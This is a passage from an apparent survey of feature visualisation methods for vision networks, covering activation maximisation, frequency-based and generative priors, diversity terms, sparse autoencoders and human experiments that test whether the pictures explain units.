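Speckle excites a unit only if it lines up precisely with the grid of filters and pooling regions. A wheel excites a wheel detector even if it moves by a few pixels. A search can use this difference by maximising the average activation over random transformations τ of the image:

maximise E[a(τ(x))].

In practice the program picks a new random transformation at every step. Moving one-pixel-wide stripes sideways by one pixel swaps light and dark, so the gradients from the two positions largely cancel, whereas a broad edge gets almost the same gradient from both positions.

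Mahendran and Vedaldi use only small shifts, which they call jitter. The shifts range up to about a quarter of the layer's stride, or 0 to 3 pixels for a fifth-layer unit with a stride of 16 pixels. In their picture of AlexNet's tree-frog class, jitter made the structures larger and crisper. They then displayed the first few units of each layer, without selecting the ones that looked meaningful. The patterns became more complex with depth, and some suggested objects or parts of objects, but most were hard to name. These units are probably a fairer sample than the hand-picked pictures of Yosinski and colleagues.

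The search in *Feature Visualization* runs for 2,560 steps. At each step, the program shifts the image by up to 16 pixels, resizes it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and shifts it again by up to 8 pixels.

Its other main technique concerns how the program stores the image. Any image is a sum of waves, and the Fourier transform F gives the coefficient of each wave. Instead of changing pixels, the program changes a set of numbers z, from which it computes the image as

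x = F⁻¹(w·z).

Here w is a fixed scale for each frequency, larger for broad waves than for fine ones, to match their strength in photographs. The chain rule multiplies the gradient for z by w, and the conversion back to an image multiplies the change by w again. With plain gradient ascent, a fine wave with w = 0.1 therefore changes a hundredth as fast as a broad wave with w = 1 and the same gradient. The program also transforms the colours so that they vary independently, because red, green and blue tend to rise and fall together in photographs.

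Unlike blur, this technique doesn't rule out any image. The best image stays the same, and fine detail can still build up if the gradient keeps pointing towards it. The technique changes the path of the search, and so which local maximum it is likely to reach. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert could not tell whether the technique merely speeds up the search or also acts as a regulariser. Images made without it kept improving when they ran the search for much longer, which suggests that it mainly saves time. But when they switched off all the other regularisers, it also seemed to reduce fine patterns.

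Later descriptions sometimes credit the Fourier transform itself with this effect. Zhu and Cangelosi write that the representation inherently suppresses high-frequency artefacts, but their published algorithm omits the scale w. Without it, changing from pixels to Fourier coefficients only rotates the axes, and plain gradient ascent follows the same path as it would on pixels. The random shifts, rotations and changes of size in their algorithm are a more likely cause of the smoother pictures. With 1,000 steps per picture, they obtained edges and gratings in the first layers of MobileNet and textures such as fur in the later ones.

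### Fixed magnitudes

The 2017 recipe works less well on newer networks. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023), Fel, Boissin and colleagues used it to make pictures for every class of a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of patches. On average, these pictures had much more energy in fine waves than ImageNet photographs. Fel's team did not see this in older networks such as VGG. They suspect that the scale w slows the growth of these waves but cannot stop it in a very deep network.

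Their method, MACO, takes the choice away from the search. It writes each Fourier coefficient as r·e^(iφ), where r is the magnitude (the strength of the wave) and φ is the phase (its position). The program fixes every r at its average over ImageNet photographs and changes only the phases:

x = F⁻¹(r·e^(iφ)), with φ chosen to maximise the activation.

Two images that differ only in phase can look very different. The rows (3, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 3, 0, 0), for example, have the same magnitudes at every frequency. Experiments on human vision suggest that people recognise objects mainly by phase.

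Fixing the magnitudes also fixes the norm, since the sum of the squared pixel values depends only on them. MACO is therefore a stricter version of the 2009 problem, which fixed the total energy of the image but not how it was divided among frequencies. MACO needs no penalty and only two random transformations, a crop that covers a quarter of the image on average and a little noise.

Fixing the magnitudes also fixes the image's total energy, so parts of the image that matter little to the unit fill up with texture. Fel and colleagues therefore average the gradients from all the steps and use the result as a transparency mask, which hides the areas where the gradients were small.

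They compared MACO with the 2017 recipe on 500 class pictures for each of three networks, two transformers and the convolutional ResNetV2. They measured how far a picture lies from real images of its class within the network's own layers, the FID (a common measure of the distance between two collections of images), and how often six other classifiers recognised the intended class. Lower is better for the first two measures. Each entry gives MACO's result first.

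| Network | Distance from real images | FID | Recognised by other classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlexiViT | 1,473 against 1,815 | 231 against 250 | 64–96% against 25–61% |
| ViT | 1,097 against 1,817 | 242 against 258 | 48–84% against 25–62% |
| ResNetV2 | 1,248 against 1,837 | 313 against 318 | 82–97% against 20–64% |

The last column is the most persuasive, because six other networks should rarely recognise a pattern that depends on the quirks of one. A recognition rate above 80% therefore suggests that the pictures contain real features of the class. The improvement in FID is small, less than 2% for the convolutional network. All three measures need a known class, so they do not apply to hidden units, for which Fel and colleagues show pictures but no scores.

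They also removed parts of the method one at a time, using FlexiViT. Without the transparency mask, the crop and the noise, the class score rose from 5.1 to 11.7, but the pictures moved further from real images on both measures. The 2017 recipe showed the same trade-off, scoring 3.2 with its transformations and 12.4 without them. Evidently, the images that activate an output unit most are not the ones that look most like its class. MACO still did better than the 2017 recipe with its transformations, producing pictures that were closer to real images and had a higher class score.

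### Matching the activations of real images

A picture with natural frequencies can still repeat the same feature, such as an eye, many times. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, criticise earlier methods for producing such repetition and irrelevant background. Instead of maximising an activation, their program collects reference images, such as photographs of a class or the patches that most strongly activate a hidden unit. It then changes the synthetic image until the activations it produces in the lower layers have a similar distribution to those produced by the reference images.

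For each channel, the program sorts the activations of both images and compares them rank by rank. Suppose a channel's activations are (5, 1, 3) for the synthetic image and (2, 8, 4) for the reference. The target for the 5 is then 8, the target for the 1 is 2, and the target for the 3 is 4. The loss is the mean squared difference between (5, 1, 3) and (8, 2, 4), which is 11/3, or about 3.7.

Sorting discards position, so an eye may appear anywhere, but the number of eyes affects the loss. If the reference gives (0, 0, 0, 9) and a synthetic image with four copies of the pattern gives (9, 9, 9, 9), three of the four values differ by 9 and the loss is about 61.

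For hidden units, matching the activation distributions alone would also reproduce features that are irrelevant to the unit. If most of the reference patches for a beak detector also show grass, the lower channels for grass will be active, and the generated image will contain grass. Görgün and colleagues therefore multiply each activation by a relevance score before they match the distributions. They compute the score with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a unit's activation back through the network and divides it among the lower units. Any error in this backward pass carries over to the image.

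A class picture takes about 40 seconds to generate, compared with 23 to 28 for MACO, and a picture of a hidden unit takes two to three minutes. Görgün and colleagues report clearer pictures than earlier methods produced for both convolutional networks and transformers, and say that a user study supports this. They acknowledge that objects with a complicated spatial arrangement still come out badly, as one might expect from a loss that ignores position.

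VITAL loses much of what distinguishes activation maximisation from searching a dataset. If the reference patches lack one of the patterns that excite a unit, no term in the loss will add that pattern to the visualisation.

### Learned generators

A stronger prior restricts the search to images that a second network can draw. A generator G is a network that has learned from photographs to turn a short list of numbers, z, into a realistic image. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues used one for activation maximisation in 2016. Instead of the pixels, the program changes z:

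z* = arg max a(G(z)).

The gradient passes from the unit to the pixels, then through the generator G to its input z, while both networks' weights stay fixed. Every candidate is an output of G, so the images have little fine speckle. *Feature Visualization* describes the results of learned priors as the most photorealistic.

The restriction can also exclude inputs that maximise the activation. For example, if a generator for the small network can only draw rows with a single edge, the search will find (3, 3, 3, 0, 0) but never (3, 0, 3, 0, 0), although both give the maximum activation of 6.

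The most recent version replaces the single best image with a whole distribution of images. Zhou and colleagues derive this distribution from an explicit compromise. Let p be the distribution of natural images and s the activation. Among all distributions q whose average activation is at least m, they choose the one closest to p, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(q/p) over images drawn from q. The solution is

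q(x) ∝ p(x)·e^(βs(x)),

where a higher target m requires a larger β.

Reweighting a finite dataset in this way can leave only a few extreme images. Zhou and colleagues therefore draw new images from q with a diffusion model, a network that turns noise into a realistic image by removing a little noise at each step. At each step they also shift the image slightly in the direction that raises the activation.

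They argue that a single best image is a poor summary even when the prior is right, because the peak of a distribution can be quite unlike typical samples from it. For example, suppose each of the 154,587 values of an image is drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. The most probable image is a uniform grey with a norm of 0, yet almost every image drawn has a norm close to 393 and looks like static. Similarly, the image that most activates a unit may be a caricature unlike any of the images the unit usually responds to.

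Zhou and colleagues tested their sampler on 100 learned features of DINOv3, a recent vision model, rather than on single units. They compared it with MACO and with DiffExplainer, which searches for a text prompt that makes a diffusion model produce strongly activating images. They tuned all three methods to reach similar activations and scored the images with two automatic measures of quality, where higher scores are better.

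| Method | Average activation | QualiCLIP | NRQM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 16.5 | 0.42 | 4.49 |
| DiffExplainer | 15.3 | 0.33 | 6.75 |
| Guided diffusion | 16.2 | 0.58 | 6.78 |

The quality scores are biased towards methods that use diffusion models, which have learned to make good-looking photographs. Fel and colleagues excluded learned priors from their comparison for this reason. The activations are more informative, because they show that fairly natural images can excite these features about as strongly as MACO's less natural ones.

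### The dispute over priors

*Feature Visualization* places all these methods on a scale, from search without a regulariser, which returns noise, to search through a dataset, which returns only real photographs. These photographs also include whatever happens to accompany the unit's pattern. The main advantage of synthesis is that it can separate the pattern from what accompanies it. For example, if a unit responds only to birds, adding a branch to the image would not raise its activation, so the search does not favour images with branches.

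A generator that acts as a strong prior can add things to the image that don't excite the unit. If nearly all the birds in its training photographs sit on branches, it will tend to draw both bird and branch, whichever of them excites the unit. Fel and colleagues conclude that the studied network's contribution can't be separated from the generator's, so they accept only minimal priors.

Erhan and colleagues had encountered the problem in 2009. A deep belief network can generate images, so they fixed one hidden unit at its active value and used the network to generate digits. The results looked like whole digits, whereas activation maximisation produced what looked like parts of images. They thought the parts might describe the unit more accurately, because other units had helped to produce the whole digits.

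Zhou and colleagues reply that simple regularisers are priors too. The image that maximises s(x) − λR(x) is the most probable image under a distribution proportional to e^(s(x) − λR(x)), in which e^(−λR(x)) takes the place of the distribution of natural images. Penalising total variation, for instance, amounts to assuming that natural images are smooth. The small network supports their argument, since the choice between two simple penalties determined whether the picture showed one edge or stripes.

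I think this reply is right but incomplete, because one of the two kinds of prior is easier to allow for than the other.

Total variation adds smoothness, which we can discount when we interpret the image. A generator's contribution is harder to discount because nobody can list what it has learned about birds.

The published measurements do not settle whether a feature of the synthetic picture comes from the unit or the prior, because most of them are based on resemblance to photographs, which a strong prior guarantees. A more direct check is to paint out the feature, such as a branch, and measure the activation again. If the activation is unchanged, the branch probably came from the prior. Comparing pictures made with different priors also helps, since a pattern that appears in all of them is less likely to come from any one prior.

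Neither check can recover a pattern that the prior has excluded. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that a picture may have to depart from the frequencies of natural images to reveal what a network has learned, including any spurious features it uses. Zhou and colleagues similarly acknowledge that their own method may favour plausible images and miss unnatural patterns that affect the model's output.

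## Units that respond to several unlike patterns

A synthesised image shows one pattern that excites a unit, but very different patterns may excite it just as much. An invariant unit responds to one kind of thing in many forms, while a polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated things. *Feature Visualization* gives an example of each from InceptionV1. Unit 9 of layer mixed5a is invariant and responds to many kinds of ball. Unit 55 of layer mixed4e is polysemantic and responds to cats, foxes and the bodies of cars.

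If a unit responds to different kinds of ball, a picture of one ball is incomplete but suggests the right category. A picture of a cat's face is more misleading if the unit also responds to cars, because nobody would guess that from the picture.

### Why repeating the search is not enough

The obvious remedy is to run activation maximisation again from different random starts. When Erhan and colleagues did this with nine starts per unit, most starts led to roughly the same pattern. *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* (Cadena, Weis and colleagues, 2018) shows that a unit can respond to more than one pattern even when different starts lead to the same one.

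Their example is the complex cell, a neuron in the visual cortex that responds to stripes of a certain width and orientation, wherever the light and dark bands fall. In an idealised model, the cell adds the squared responses of two striped filters that are a quarter of a wave apart. If the stripes have phase φ, the two responses are cos φ and sin φ, and their squares add up to 1 for every φ. Because every phase gives the same total, activation maximisation from random starting images would end at many different phases.

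In a more realistic model, the cell pools several filters that don't match perfectly. Its response varies slightly with phase but stays above 80% of the maximum. This variation leaves a single best phase, which four of six searches reached. The resulting pictures look like those of a unit that responds only to that phase.

### One search for each cluster of top images

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, choose the starting images instead of leaving them to chance. The objective is still the activation minus a regularising penalty. For a hidden unit in their version of AlexNet, the procedure is as follows:

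1. Rank ImageNet's 50,000 validation images by the unit's activation and keep the top 1,000.
2. Record the activations of the unit's whole layer for each of these images.
3. Reduce each list of activations to 50 numbers with principal component analysis, then to two with t-SNE, which places similar images close together.
4. Divide the resulting points into clusters.
5. Average the 15 images nearest the centre of each cluster.
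6. Run activation maximisation from each of these average images.

For class scores, they grouped all the training images of the class into ten clusters. The pictures for "grocery store" included rows of fruit and vegetables, a scene with a cashier and a shop front. For hidden units, they saw no noticeable variety in the first two layers. From the third layer on, a unit's pictures differed in rotation, pose and colour, and in higher layers they showed different numbers or kinds of object. The researchers picked the published examples by hand, so the examples do not show how common such variety is.

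Each search starts from an average of photographs, so some of the variety could come from the photographs. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by starting from blends of two photographs from different clusters. The search usually produced one type of image or the other instead of a mixture, and it changed the details. For instance, a search that started from ostriches on a grassy plain produced a similar scene with a different number of ostriches. The starting image therefore seems to determine the type of image and its colours, but the search does more than copy it.

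The search can also end at a different type of image from the one it started with. Starting from a stuffed pepper, it produced a whole one. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the network may never have learned to associate the stuffing with peppers, or that whole peppers are so common in the training images that searches tend to end there. A search's failure to produce a type is therefore weak evidence that the unit does not respond to it.

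In the fully connected layers, searches from very different starting images sometimes led to the same picture. Searches that started from a white photocopier and a truck both ended at a yellow dog. For some units, the shared result combined different objects, such as a yellow dog and a bathtub in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*.

Another unit's picture looked like a mixture of a turtle and a scuba diver. The unit's top 15 images included turtles, divers, whales and sharks. The clusters may have failed to separate several patterns, or the unit may respond to "something underwater". Deconvnet projections did not settle the question. The answer depends partly on definitions, since the unit is polysemantic if turtles and divers count as unrelated and invariant if both count as underwater scenes.

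### Rewarding differences between pictures

A program can also synthesise several images at once and reward them for being different. *Feature Visualization* compares images by their Gram matrices, which record how strongly each pair of channels responds at the same positions. For channels i and j, the entry is

G_ij = Σ a_i(p)·a_j(p),

summed over all positions p. The program adds up the cosine similarities between the matrices of every pair of images and subtracts the total from the objective.

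Suppose a layer has two channels and two positions. In one image, the first channel responds at the left and the second at the right, both with an activation of 1, so the entries are (1, 0, 0, 1). A second image with left and right swapped has the same entries, so the similarity is 1 and there is no reward. If both channels respond at the left in the second image, its entries are (1, 1, 1, 1) and the similarity falls to 0.71. The term therefore rewards new combinations of features, but not the same combinations in new positions.

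Diverse pictures can correct a mistaken reading of a unit. The ordinary picture of unit 143 in mixed4a contained eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the unit responded to the tops of dogs' heads. Some of the diverse pictures had no eyes, and one had upward curves, so the unit seemed to respond mostly to fur. Photographs broadly confirmed this, although one showed a spoon with a texture and colour similar to fur.

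Cadena and colleagues optimise a batch of images x₁, …, xₙ for a unit at a single position. They maximise

Σ a(xᵢ) + α·Σ log p(xᵢ) + λ·min d(xᵢ, xⱼ),

where p is a learned model of natural images and d is the Euclidean distance between two images' activations in the layer below. The last term depends only on the two most similar images in the batch.

They use the minimum distance because a high average doesn't guarantee variety. Suppose we spread six striped images evenly over all phases, 60° apart. The average phase difference between two images is 108°. If we instead put three images at one phase and three at the opposite phase, the average is still 108°, but the minimum falls from 60° to 0°.

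The weight λ controls how much activation is lost in exchange for variety. Cadena and colleagues try a range of values and choose the largest that keeps the batch's average activation above 90% of the maximum (80% for the model of the complex cell). For the complex cell, a suitable λ spread the images evenly over all phases, while too large a value produced images that excited it less. The rule limits only the average, so a batch with five images at 100% and one at 50% would still satisfy it.

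They applied the method to the early and middle layers of VGG-19. Some units responded to a texture, such as a dark grid, wherever its lines fell. Others responded to a shape at a fixed place, such as a circular pattern in the lower half of the receptive field, even when its size and colour changed. In some cases, maximising a whole channel would have hidden the shape. One unit responded strongly to a circular pattern with rays, but an image made to excite its channel at all positions looked like a field of slanted edges.

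### Differences that come from the reward

A diversity term can also add differences unrelated to what excites the unit. Suppose a unit reads three pixels with weights (1, −1, 0), so it responds to a fall in brightness from the first pixel to the second. The rows (3, 0, 0) and (3, 0, 3) both give 3. A term that rewards pixel differences between images will tend to produce one of each, and a viewer might conclude that the unit detects both single edges and stripes. The images correctly show that the unit still responds when the third pixel is bright, but that pixel contributes nothing to the response.

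*Feature Visualization* reports that the diversity term can add unrelated details, such as eyes, to some pictures. Painting out the eyes and measuring the activation again would show whether they affect it. The term can also make the pictures differ in unnatural ways. For the ball unit, one might want separate pictures of footballs, golf balls and tennis balls, but nothing in the term favours that division.

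The distance in Cadena and colleagues' objective counts every channel of the layer below, including any to which the unit gives almost no weight. Part of the measured variety could therefore come from differences that barely affect the unit. In one layer of the trained network, the minimum distance between images could grow by a factor of between two and about 100 while the average activation stayed above 90%. When Cadena and colleagues repeated the analysis on a copy of VGG-19 with random weights, its units were much less invariant, so the architecture alone doesn't explain the variety.

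The early layers of ResNet-50 showed less variety on average, and almost none of their units responded to a texture wherever it appeared. Both networks were trained on ImageNet, and ordinary activation maximisation would not have revealed this difference.

### Random combinations of units

In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues questioned the assumption, shared by all these methods, that the single unit is the right thing to visualise. They ranked images by a randomly weighted sum of many units' activations instead of by one unit's activation. Such a sum measures how far the layer's activations extend in a random direction rather than along a single unit's axis. The top images for random directions seemed to have as much in common as those for single units. Bau and colleagues quote the 2013 paper's conclusion that there is "no distinction" between the two.

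Bau and colleagues tested this claim on the 256 units of the fifth layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes. They applied a random rotation, which replaces the 256 activations at each position with 256 mixtures of them. They counted how many different labelled concepts the mixtures matched, using Network Dissection's overlap score. The count was 80% lower than for the original units, and smaller rotations reduced it less.

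The loss did not come from destroying information, because the next layer could undo the rotation exactly. To check whether a network could learn from rotated activations, Zhou and colleagues retrained the layers above the rotation. They reached an accuracy of 51.7%, compared with 51.9% when they retrained the same layers without a rotation. Rotation also lowered the count in two other networks, one trained on a scene dataset with more categories and one on ImageNet.

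The two results can both hold because Szegedy and colleagues looked at the strongest responses, while the overlap score covers the whole dataset. Suppose a layer of 256 units has 25 groups of ten, the units in each group respond to one kind of object with activations of 10, and every unit has a random weight with a standard deviation of 1/16. The weighted sum for each kind of object is then random, with a standard deviation of about 2.

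The highest of the 25 kinds will typically reach about 3.9, and its photographs fill the top of the ranking and look coherent. But about four kinds, including that one, will typically exceed 2, so the direction also responds at least half as strongly to several other objects. A single unit in this layer responds to only one kind. The two cases can be told apart using a score over the whole dataset, but not from nine top images. The random combination in which Zhou and colleagues saw only heads among the top patches is a real example.

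The experiments also differed in the layers they used and in who or what judged the images. *Feature Visualization* describes both results as broadly plausible, and reports that random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than units do. This is probably in part because the ReLU acts on each unit separately, which makes training more likely to align features with individual units.

Units have an advantage over random directions, but they may not be the best choice. Unit 55 still responds to both cats and cars, and a carefully chosen direction that combines several units might separate them.

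### Sparse autoencoders

One explanation for polysemantic units is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has units. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) describes how a network can do this by spreading each feature over several units, in directions that are not at right angles to one another.

Suppose two units have activations (1, 0) for a ball, (0, 1) for a car and (0.6, 0.8) for a cat. The first unit responds to balls and cats, and the second to cars and cats. Both units are polysemantic, but each of the three activation directions corresponds to only one kind of object.

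A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to find such directions. It approximates a layer's activation vector x by

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …,

where b is a constant vector, the d's are learned directions and the f's state how active each direction is. There are usually more directions than units. An encoder, typically a single layer of weights followed by a ReLU, computes the f's from x. Training minimises

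‖x − x̂‖² + λ·Σ fᵢ,

so the autoencoder has to reconstruct the activations while keeping most of the f's at zero.

In the example, (0.6, 0.8) could mean a cat with strength 1, or a ball with strength 0.6 and a car with strength 0.8. The penalty is proportional to 1 in the first case and 1.4 in the second, so training favours the cat, which would be wrong if the photograph contained a faint ball and a car.

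Each f is a function of the pixels, so the methods for visualising units also work for directions. We can rank images by f, or pass its gradient back through the encoder to the pixels. Researchers usually call these learned directions features.

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on five early layers, with two to eight times as many features as units. She interpreted the features using synthesised pictures, along with photographs sampled from ten bands of activation. She also measured their responses to artificial curves, as in the earlier study of curve detectors. Some features matched the known curve detectors, and others responded to orientations that no single unit covered. This is good evidence that looking only at units had missed something, because the measured responses don't depend on anyone's interpretation of a picture.

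Gorton also examined unit 359 of mixed3b, which responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder divided it mainly into three features, one for each orientation and one that still responded to both. With a larger λ, the feature for both orientations became weaker and the other two became stronger. This result supports Gorton's suspicion that the combined feature was a failure of the autoencoder, but it also shows that the features depend on λ, which the researcher chooses. She presents her cases as examples and does not claim a general trend.

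Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, continued with layers mixed4a to mixed4e, which include the layer containing the cat-and-car unit. His autoencoders have 16 times as many features as units and keep only the 32 strongest features for each activation vector. Some features responded to animals facing left or right, and others to dogs' fur or legs. The synthesised pictures usually agreed with the photographs but were often too abstract to interpret without them. Finding better directions evidently does not remove the older problems of activation maximisation.

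Features can also respond to several unlike things. Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, applied a sparse autoencoder to the last pooled layer of a ResNet-18 trained on ten classes. Activation maximisation for one feature produced clear golf balls, while the top images for another included both churches and petrol pumps. Flovik calls the second a "tower" feature, which would make it invariant. This reading is plausible because some old petrol pumps are shaped like columns, but it relies on the same kind of judgement as interpreting the "something underwater" unit.

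### How interpretable the learned features are

Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, tested features from three recent vision models, each on three datasets. These models represent an image as a grid of patches. The test asks whether a verbal description of a feature predicts its activations:

1. A captioning model describes each cell of a 4 by 4 grid over the image.
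2. A language model reads the captions and activations for five of the feature's top images and proposes a concept.
3. The language model then predicts the activations for five other top images and five random ones, from their captions alone.
4. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the actual activations.

The table gives averages over the nine combinations of model and dataset, calculated from their results. R² measures how well the autoencoder reconstructs the activations, where 1 is perfect. The monosemanticity score measures the similarity between images that activate a feature.

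| Autoencoder | R² | Monosemanticity | Description score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 0.96 | 0.040 | 0.26 |
| Keeps only the strongest features | 0.94 | 0.022 | 0.08 |
| Matching pursuit (selects features one at a time) | 0.95 | 0.006 | 0.35 |

All three reconstruct the activations well, but the descriptions predict them only moderately well at best. Matching pursuit also comes last on one measure of interpretability and first on the other. Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that no single measure of this kind can establish that features are interpretable.

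A low score may also reflect poor captions, because a feature can respond to a visual detail that the captioning model leaves out. To check the method, the researchers asked people to do the same task for two features, which both people and the language model tended to describe as "branches" and "water". The human and model scores had a correlation of 0.62 across images, but there were so few images that the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.13 to 0.87.

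The comparison covers only sparse autoencoders, so it doesn't show whether their features are easier to interpret than the models' own units. Chiaburu and colleagues call the evidence on this question inconclusive. Several studies of language and protein models find the learned features easier to interpret, while others find them unstable.

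## Tests of whether the pictures explain a unit

Chiaburu and colleagues tested verbal descriptions by using them to predict activations. Pictures can be tested the same way. If a picture explains a unit, someone who has studied the picture should be able to predict how the unit responds to new images.

A picture's appearance cannot show whether it explains a unit, especially if the picture is synthesised. An essay from Explainable Intelligent Systems points out that researchers keep a change to the synthesis method when it makes the pictures easier to understand. The methods have therefore been selected to produce clear pictures, so a clear picture is weak evidence that the unit itself is easy to understand.

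### The standard test

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, ran the first such test on hidden units. Each trial concerns one unit:

1. The participant sees nine images that excite the unit strongly on one side of the screen, and nine that excite it as little as possible on the other. These are the reference images.
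2. Two new photographs, the queries, appear in the middle. One excites the unit strongly and the other weakly.
3. The participant picks the photograph that they think excites the unit more, and rates their confidence from 1 to 3.
4. The screen shows the right answer.

Participants who guess will be right about 50% of the time. They don't need to know what a unit is, because the experimenters can describe the strongly activating images as a computer program's favourites.

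One version of the test used reference images synthesised with the recipe from *Feature Visualization*, and the other used photographs from ImageNet's validation set. The two query images were photographs in both versions. One ranked between 91st and 110th of the 50,000 validation images by how strongly it activated the unit, and the other was among the 20 that activated it least.

In the first experiment, ten people who knew convolutional networks judged 45 units of InceptionV1. They chose correctly in 82% of trials with synthesised references and in 92% with natural ones. Without references they were close to chance. With natural references, their correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster, and they were very confident much more often.

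Synthesised images therefore tell people something about a unit. But participants made more than twice as many errors with them as with the photographs, which Borowski and colleagues had included only as a simple baseline.

A second experiment covered 80 units and had 23 participants, 13 of whom had no experience with convolutional networks. It also varied the number of reference images.

| Reference images | Accuracy with synthesised | Accuracy with natural |
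|---|---|---|
| One that excites the unit strongly | 65% | 73% |
| Nine that excite it strongly and nine weakly | 72% | 91% |

The bottom row repeats the conditions of the first experiment. The result for natural images barely changed, but the result for synthesised images fell by ten percentage points, so the original 82% is probably less reliable than the original figure for natural images. Laypeople did about as well as experts.

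The first experiment included nine units that the researchers hand-picked because their pictures looked easy to interpret. Participants did only slightly better on these than on the 36 units chosen at random. Published pictures may be more representative than critics feared, although nine units are too few to rule out a moderate difference.

Results for single units varied more. For one unit, four of ten participants answered correctly with synthesised references, but nine did with natural ones. For another unit it was the other way round. Ten answers are a small sample, but these results are some reason to look at both kinds of picture.

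### Is the comparison fair?

Natural reference images have an advantage when the query images are natural too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how units behave on natural images. The synthesised images also excited the units about ten times as strongly as the photographs did. When the researchers stopped the synthesis early, so that the images excited the units only as strongly as the photographs, the images had little contrast and hardly any recognisable patterns.

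The reply is reasonable but incomplete. If a bird detector's top photographs all show birds on branches, a participant who believes the unit detects branches will still pick the right query image, since it probably shows a bird on a branch too. Synthesised images are supposed to show which of the two the unit detects, but the standard test doesn't measure whether they do.

### Predicting the effect of covering part of an image

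In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested whether people can tell which part of an image excites a unit. Participants see two copies of a photograph that excites the unit strongly, each with a 90 by 90 pixel square covered. In one copy, the square is where it lowers the activation most, and in the other, where it leaves the activation highest. Participants have to pick the copy that still excites the unit more. Someone who thinks that a bird detector responds to branches should pick the wrong copy.

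The researchers recruited 323 people through Mechanical Turk and again used units of InceptionV1. Each participant saw one kind of reference image:

| Nine reference images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Synthesised | 67% |
| Natural, synthesised and natural mixed, or natural with all but the most important part blurred | 66–67% |
| None | 60% |

People who saw no reference pictures still beat chance, presumably because some squares cover things that look important. Simple rules also beat chance. Always choosing the copy in which the main object is more visible gives 63%, and so does always choosing the copy whose square covers the less varied pixels. People who saw the pictures scored about seven points higher than people who didn't, and about four points higher than either rule.

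Careless participants are an unlikely explanation. Two of the researchers answered all the trials themselves and did only one to six points better.

This is the most direct evidence against the claim that synthesised images isolate the cause of a unit's response. If they did so better than photographs, participants should have performed better with them here. They did not, but photographs also lost the advantage they had in the standard test. In that test, the two queries show different things, so participants can match their general content to the references. Here both queries have the same content, which suggests that part of the photographs' earlier advantage may have come from such matching.

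Some of the low scores are due to the test rather than the pictures. A square of fixed size may cover only part of the pattern, or cover other things as well. In some trials, the unit's activation also differed little between the two copies, and participants tended to do better when the difference was larger. Accuracy varied widely between units. Participants found a few units easy, but scored not far above chance on many.

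### Larger and newer networks

All these results come from InceptionV1, a 2014 network that researchers had used to develop the synthesis recipe. Larger networks might be easier to interpret, because with more units, fewer features should have to share one. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) checked this in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* by repeating the standard test on nine networks.

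The networks ranged from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Two were trained on 400 million captioned images instead of ImageNet's roughly 1 million images. Another was a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 randomly chosen units, and 30 people judged each unit.

With natural references, accuracy was around 80% for every network, and most differences between networks were not statistically significant. Neither more weights nor more training images improved accuracy. The newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, did slightly worse than InceptionV1.

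Synthesised reference images were less helpful than photographs for all seven convolutional networks. The researchers made none for the two transformers because they found no method they trusted. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 gave much better results with synthesised images than the ordinary one, as one would expect if its gradients lead less often to meaningless speckle, but photographs still helped far more.

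The recipe had been tuned for InceptionV1, which could have put the other networks at a disadvantage. Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted the number of steps and the strength of the diversity term for each unit to reduce this problem. The tuning can't explain the results for natural references, because those involve no synthesis.

The 80% accuracy depends heavily on the choice of queries, which were the photographs that activated the unit most and least. Accuracy fell sharply when the queries had less extreme activations.

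### A program in place of the participants

Testing 767 units took more than 1,900 people, and a single network can have many thousands of units. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) replaced the participants with a program that completes the same kind of trial using a measure of how similar two images look to people.

For example, suppose that the first query has an average similarity of 0.6 to the strongly activating references and 0.3 to the weakly activating ones, while the second has 0.5 and 0.4. The difference is 0.3 for the first query and 0.1 for the second, so the program should choose the first. A unit gets a high score if such choices are usually right and the margin is wide.

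Brendel Group's *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, a web page that accompanies the paper, reports that the program's scores correlate strongly with the human results from 2023 and rank the networks in the same order. A workshop paper of the same title describes a new experiment with people that tested the program's predictions. This is stronger evidence than agreement with old data, which a program can be designed to fit.

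But the program's success casts doubt on the test itself. The program compares images by their appearance, without identifying what the unit detects or what its pictures have in common. If that is enough to predict people's scores, people may be doing much the same thing, and a high score doesn't show that they have understood the unit.

### Answering by elimination

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, describe a more specific shortcut. In one of their example trials, the weakly activating reference images make clear that the unit is not a corn detector. One of the two query images matches those references, so a participant can correctly choose the other without being able to say what the strongly activating images have in common.

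Some participants in the first study had already reported this strategy to Borowski and colleagues, saying that the choice was trivial once they had recognised the weakly activating query.

To measure the effect, Colin and colleagues kept the weakly activating references but replaced the strongly activating ones with images from the middle of the unit's ranking, around the 25,000th of 50,000. These images contain little or no information about what excites the unit. If the test measured only how well people understand what excites the unit, accuracy should have dropped to 50%.

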